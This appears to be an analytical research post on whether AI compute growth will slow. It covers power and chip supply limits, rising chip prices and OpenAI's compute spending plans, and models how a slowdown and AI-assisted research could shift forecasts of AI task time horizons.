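Developers can afford the power stations they need, but often can't connect them quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that building, fuelling and operating gas plants for a large group of AI chips would add about 20% to hardware costs. A gas or solar plant took less than two years to build, but connecting a new power source to the US grid took an average of five years. Transformers took up to two years to arrive, and a transmission line took about ten years to build. Generating power on site avoids some of these delays.

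By late 2026, supply delays kept at least one large buyer from spending all it had planned. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its expected capital expenditure for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. The cut is small compared with the $720–740 billion planned by the four largest US cloud companies, whose third-quarter spending was still 84% higher than a year earlier.

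TSMC's inspection suggests that power wasn't stopping most customers from installing new chips. Its chairman had a reason to reassure investors, but if he were wrong, TSMC would be left with idle factories. OpenAI's forecast suggests somewhat slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the company expects its power capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5x a year from 2025, after roughly tripling in each of the two previous years.

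### The 2024 assessment of scaling to 2030

In the same 2024 assessment, Epoch AI asked whether the largest training run could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training used, would probably be feasible. Epoch estimated what suppliers could provide if developers were willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars.

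| Limit | Largest feasible training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across many sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

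Chip production has since grown faster than such a run requires. The run would need the computing power of almost 20 million H100s, so if one developer could get a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents. The world's total tripled during 2025 to about 20 million, and at that pace it would pass 100 million in mid-2027.

Power also seems to have kept up. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 3 gigawatts across North America at the end of 2023. By January 2026, AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In July, Epoch AI estimated that they were using tens of gigawatts. These totals are worldwide, so they aren't directly comparable with the US forecast, but they make a shortfall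 unlikely so far.

The assessment was less accurate about which shortages would come first. It predicted that power would limit training before chips did. For chips, it listed packaging and HBM as the main constraints. It described processor supply as unlikely to be a constraint, because Nvidia's H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip in 2024. Two years later, TSMC couldn't make enough leading-edge processors. Power could still become the tighter limit by 2030, since the required sites are much larger than today's.

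The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, in July 2025. Reaching 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, 400 times as much compute, by mid-2030 would take growth of about 3.3x a year. The capacity of the largest single site is growing at a similar rate. Hyperion should have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and if the largest site's capacity then kept growing 3.3x a year, one site would have 20 million by mid-2029.

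### When extra spending raises prices

In the growth accounting, compute growth is the sum of growth in spending and growth in price-performance. During a shortage, however, more spending raises chip prices, which lowers price-performance. If chip makers can deliver only a fixed number of chips and all buyers double their budgets, the price doubles and nobody gets more compute. One developer can still get more by outbidding the others, but the others then get less.

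In practice, supply responds somewhat to higher prices. Let *Q* be the computing power sold each year, *p* its price per unit, *c* the production cost per unit, and *K* the amount suppliers would deliver if price equalled cost. Buyers spend *S* = *pQ*. If ε is the percentage by which supply rises when *p*/*c* rises by one percent, then *Q* = *K*(*p*/*c*)<sup>ε</sup>, and the growth rates satisfy

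$$g_Q=\frac{g_K+\varepsilon\,(g_S+g_c)}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Here *g<sub>c</sub>* is the rate at which production costs fall. Growth in compute is a weighted average of what factories can add and what the extra money would buy if prices followed costs. The table assumes that each year spending doubles, production costs fall by a factor of 1.4, and *K* doubles.

| Response of supply to price | Growth in compute sold | Growth in compute per dollar |
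|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 0) | 2.0x a year | None |
| Moderate (ε = 1) | 2.4x a year | 1.18x a year |
| Very strong | 2.8x a year | 1.4x a year |

Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital expenditure to higher prices for memory and other components, Tom's Hardware reports. At the old prices, the same equipment would cost 13% less. Getting 13% less equipment per dollar would reduce a 1.4x annual gain in price-performance to about 1.2x.

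Developers that rent chips may have lost more. Between January and October 2026, rents rose 35% for Nvidia's H100 and 120% for its newer B200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A developer that tripled its spending and paid the increased B200 rent for all its chips would get only 1.36 times as much chip time. Large developers hold long contracts, so most of their compute probably costs less than that. Rental prices are also hard to measure. In mid-October, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in one index of transactions but $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

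A rough calculation for the whole industry points to a smaller loss. TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to increase capital expenditure by 106% in 2026, according to 金融界's *TrendForce上调九大云巨头资本开支预测 今年总额将超9570亿美元* (2026). Epoch AI finds that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. Compute per dollar would then have improved about 1.26x, less than the 1.49x a year between 2023 and 2025. The spending and capacity figures cover different companies and periods, and some of the spending pays for buildings that don't yet hold chips.

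Part of the extra money goes to suppliers as profit. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose 51% from a year earlier and its net profit rose 69%, both in Taiwan dollars. High profits encourage suppliers to expand, which eventually relieves the shortage. But 金融界 notes that buyers now face rising construction and financing costs while their future revenue is uncertain. High prices could therefore stop spending from rising before the new factories open.

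If the factories open in time, compute could grow faster than spending for a while as prices fall back. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary, because more than a trillion dollars' worth of data centres is on the way and the surge in demand in early 2026 came mainly from software development. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives reasons to expect a longer shortage, estimating that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4x a year while demand for tokens grows about 10x. It calls these estimates highly uncertain.

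Scarcity also forces developers to choose between users and research. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. If developers prioritize paying customers, their R&D compute will grow more slowly than their total compute. More efficient hardware makes this less likely. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6x, so developers could serve many more users without taking chips from research.

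## What models forecast if compute growth slows

Under OpenAI's plans, rapid growth in its spending on R&D compute will end before 2030. Forecasters have used plans like these to estimate when AI will reach particular time horizons. Their estimates differ by years, mainly because they disagree about how soon slower compute growth would affect capability and whether AI could do enough research to make up for the slowdown.

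### A forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues started with OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. To convert dollars into operations, they assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. They also assumed that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the forecast's 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and much more slowly afterwards.

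If compute growth slows, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than on that trend. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. It assumes that capability responds to compute without delay and that AI doesn't take over research.

### Why harder milestones slip further

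Suppose a milestone is *n* doublings away and the horizon completes *m* of them before growth slows. The delay is then

$$\text{delay}=(n-m)\,(T_{\text{slow}}-T_{\text{fast}})$$

where the two *T*s are the doubling times after and before the slowdown. Every doubling left over for the slow period adds the same amount to the delay.

The table starts in mid-2025 with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Both double every seven months for two years and every 24 months after that.

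| Milestone | Doublings needed | Time on the old trend | Time with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% | 4.3 | 2.5 years | 3.8 years | 1.3 years |
| One month at 50% | 6.4 | 3.7 years | 7.9 years | 4.2 years |
| One week at 80% | 6.6 | 3.9 years | 8.4 years | 4.6 years |
| One month at 80% | 8.7 | 5.1 years | 12.5 years | 7.5 years |

The 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon. It would reach the current 50% level in 16 months on the old trend, but would take more than four and a half years at the slower pace. The example uses a sudden slowdown instead of a gradual one, but its delays in reaching a one-month horizon are close to those that Whitfill and colleagues found.

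Diminishing returns to compute make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity γ fall as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% rose from two years to seven. That horizon then takes more compute to reach, and most of the extra compute has to come after the slowdown. In the example, if the horizon and R&D compute double together, reaching one week takes 4.3 doublings of compute. If it took 8.4 doublings, the delay would be seven years.

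For this version, Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training always takes a tenth of R&D compute, and they re-estimate λ/β, the return to experiments, to match past horizons. They treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns fall and as an upper bound if returns rise.

### OpenAI's newer plans

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans sharply. In 2025, it expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030 and another $100 billion on reserve capacity (The Decoder, *OpenAI plans 100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*). In February 2026, it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030 (Business Standard, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO*, 2026). In July, the planned spending reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, 2026).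 An OpenAI presentation from the same month gives $856 billion, but this figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

The effect on time horizons depends on how much of the money goes to R&D each year. The 2025 plan implied roughly $50 billion of R&D compute in 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives expected revenue of about $200 billion for that year. Other reported projections put research at about 45% of revenue, including some $40 billion for staff and other non-compute costs.

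The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts training costs in OpenAI's early 2026 plan at $32 billion in 2026, $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a blog post that quotes a press report, gives $121 billion for 2028, slightly more for 2029 and less than $100 billion for 2030 (the post has "million", apparently a misprint). These figures match the total if OpenAI spends about $124 billion in 2029 and $98 billion in 2030. The two sources may use slightly different versions of the plan, since the blog post puts 2026 at just over $25 billion.

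The next table assumes that price-performance improves 1.4x a year and that the horizon grows as fast as R&D compute, as it roughly did in OpenAI's past data.

| Year | Spending on R&D compute | Growth in R&D compute | Implied doubling time of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $9 billion | | |
| 2026 | $32 billion | 5.0x | 5 months |
| 2027 | $65 billion | 2.8x | 8 months |
| 2028 | $121 billion | 2.6x | 9 months |
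| 2029 | about $124 billion | 1.4x | 23 months |
| 2030 | about $98 billion | 1.1x | about 7 years |

If the horizon was two hours in mid-2025, it reaches about 117 hours in 2030 under the newer plan and 60 hours under the 2025 plan. If spending then stays flat, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 under the 2025 plan, which matches the published forecast, and in 2031 under the newer plan, which has a larger budget. If R&D received the same share of the $856 billion total, the date would be another nine months earlier.

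This gain depends on what happens after 2030. Whitfill and colleagues extend the growth rate from the plan's final year, which under the newer plan would mean cutting spending by a fifth every year. The one-month milestone would then arrive in 2034, later than under the smaller 2025 budget. Such cuts are unlikely if revenue rises from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, as OpenAI's presentation forecasts. But the published dates still rely heavily on a single year's growth in one company's plan.

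If chip price-performance improved by only 1.2x a year until 2030, which recent shortages make plausible, OpenAI would lose slightly more computing power than the larger budget adds.

The expected slowdown has also moved later with each estimate. Growth slowed around 2028 in the 2025 plan, while R&D spending peaks in 2029 in the newer one. Bernstein, a research firm, expects annual spending under OpenAI's disclosed computing contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). These contracts also cover inference. Bernstein counts $614 billion through 2030, below OpenAI's latest plans, and assumes that every contract runs on schedule.

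Some models are already ahead of the forecast. By the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours, two to three times what either plan implies for that date. If that lead lasted, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2028 under the newer plan, before spending levels off. But its 80% horizon was only about an hour, roughly on the forecast path, so the long delays at higher reliability would remain.

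### The AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 also assumes that growth in compute and staff will slow, but AI research can offset the slowdown, as can doublings of the horizon that get easier over time. The model forecasts when AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff, and later its researchers.

The forecasters compared their newer model with the one behind their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. With median settings, the forecast date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a company's best programmers but works much faster and in many copies, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. They attribute about one year of the change to slower projected growth in compute and staff, one to treating experimental compute as an input to research, two to smaller gains from AI assistance before that milestone, and one to other changes in the settings.

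The one-year delay is much shorter than the four to seven years that Whitfill and colleagues forecast, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier AI Futures model already allowed for some slowdown, so the extra year comes only from using a more pessimistic projection. The milestone also comes soon after compute growth slows, which leaves less time for a delay to build up.

In this model, the shape of the horizon trend matters more than the slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, gets a median of 2029 for full automation of coding with his own settings. Replacing the accelerating trend with a plain exponential moves this to 2034. Even an exponential gives 2030 if the doubling time is four months. Like Ord, however, Kokotajlo expects the extra growth from RL to fade.

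The argument for an accelerating trend is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite at some finite date. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the trend will accelerate before 2030. Kokotajlo considered it plausible but unlikely that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of this acceleration.

Compute still matters in this model after AI automates research. Progress then depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In some of the others, AI needed more compute before it could far surpass people.

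### How long capability takes to respond

Ryan Greenblatt expects capability growth to slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth does. In his May 2025 overview for Redwood Research, he thought compute growth might slow around 2029. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more detailed version of the same argument, in which progress would be obviously slower only by 2031 or 2032.

Developers need time to learn how to run much larger training runs and to find data for them, so the benefits of new hardware arrive late. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute run out of improvements gradually. A company that stopped expanding could also learn to use its existing chips and staff better. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, algorithmic progress would take two to three years to fall to half its pace.

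In the ideas equation, a smaller λ means a longer lag. If experimental compute stops growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves after

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{\beta\, g_A}$$

years. With algorithms improving 3.5x a year and λ/β at 0.95, this takes nine months if λ is 1. A lag of two to three years requires a λ of about 0.25 to 0.4, which means that doubling the number of experiments speeds up research by only 20% to 30%. Nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between these values, and the equation leaves out the time needed to put new hardware to use.

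The length of the lag can change a forecast as much as the size of the slowdown. In the earlier example, with a lag of two and a half years, the 50% horizon would reach one month as early as on the old trend, and the delay for the 80% horizon would fall from 7.5 years to 1.4. These figures assume that progress from all sources continues at its old pace during the lag. Gains from larger training runs would probably fade sooner than gains from better algorithms, so the true delays would be longer.

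### When AI research could replace lost inputs

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs:

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% increase in research effort, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, and *k* is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one. With *r* set at 1 and *k* at 6.5, the threshold for *e* is 15%.

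At their current estimate of 9%, the product is about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms helps AI researchers produce a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.35%, and so on. Because each round is smaller than the last, progress would slow unless outside inputs kept growing.

The conclusion that feedback is still too weak depends on uncertain numbers. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10x a year (Anson Ho's best guess) instead of 3x, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so the 9% estimate would already exceed it. But the threshold would rise to 26% if each tenfold increase in effective compute added about 9 ECI points, as the Llama models suggest, instead of the 15 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' value of *k*.

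Feedback below the threshold could still offset part of a slowdown. Suppose spending and staffing level off, so that training compute and all outside research inputs grow only 1.4x a year. With algorithmic progress at its long-run rate and γ at 0.454, the horizon would double every 27 months without help from AI. With *e* at 9%, it would double every 11 months using Cunningham and colleagues' value of *k*, or every 18 months using the Llama conversion.

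The 11-month figure is hard to believe because, at recent rates of input growth, the same calculation implies that algorithmic efficiency should eventually improve about 100x a year, far above the central estimates. The Llama conversion implies 12x a year.

AI might also speed up only some kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can only double. Likewise, if two necessary steps each take half of the compute and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can't more than double. AI assistance could then shorten the doubling time only temporarily.

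A short doubling time is poor evidence that AI progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improves its own development with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, AI development can cross the threshold into self-sustaining progress before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be fast without crossing it. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is consistent with being on either side of that threshold.

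### The implied doubling times

The table compares what these views imply for the 50% horizon. The cases where spending levels off assume that compute then grows 1.4x a year.

| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing at their 2019–2025 rates | about 7 months |
| RL temporarily outgrows the compute budget | 3–4 months, then about 7 |
| Spending levels off and algorithms slow in proportion | 25–29 months |
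| The same, with Greenblatt's lag | about 7 months for two or three more years, then 25–29 |
| Spending levels off and algorithms keep their pace | 11–12 months |
| Spending levels off and AI research makes up for all the lost growth in compute | about 7 months |
| Feedback becomes self-sustaining | gets shorter over time |

The range of 25 to 29 months reflects different estimates of how fast compute grew in the past and how strongly experiments drive algorithmic progress.

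Making up for all the lost compute growth is much harder than keeping algorithmic progress at its old pace. Algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 10x a year, instead of 3.5x, to also replace the gains from larger training runs. Self-sustaining feedback could eventually push the doubling time below seven months, but only while AI kept improving the parts of research that were limiting progress.

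If spending levels off in 2029 and Greenblatt is right about the lag, the horizon could stay on its old trend until 2031 or 2032 even if progress depends heavily on compute. During those years, no one could tell from the trend alone whether AI research had replaced the lost inputs or the slowdown hadn't arrived yet.
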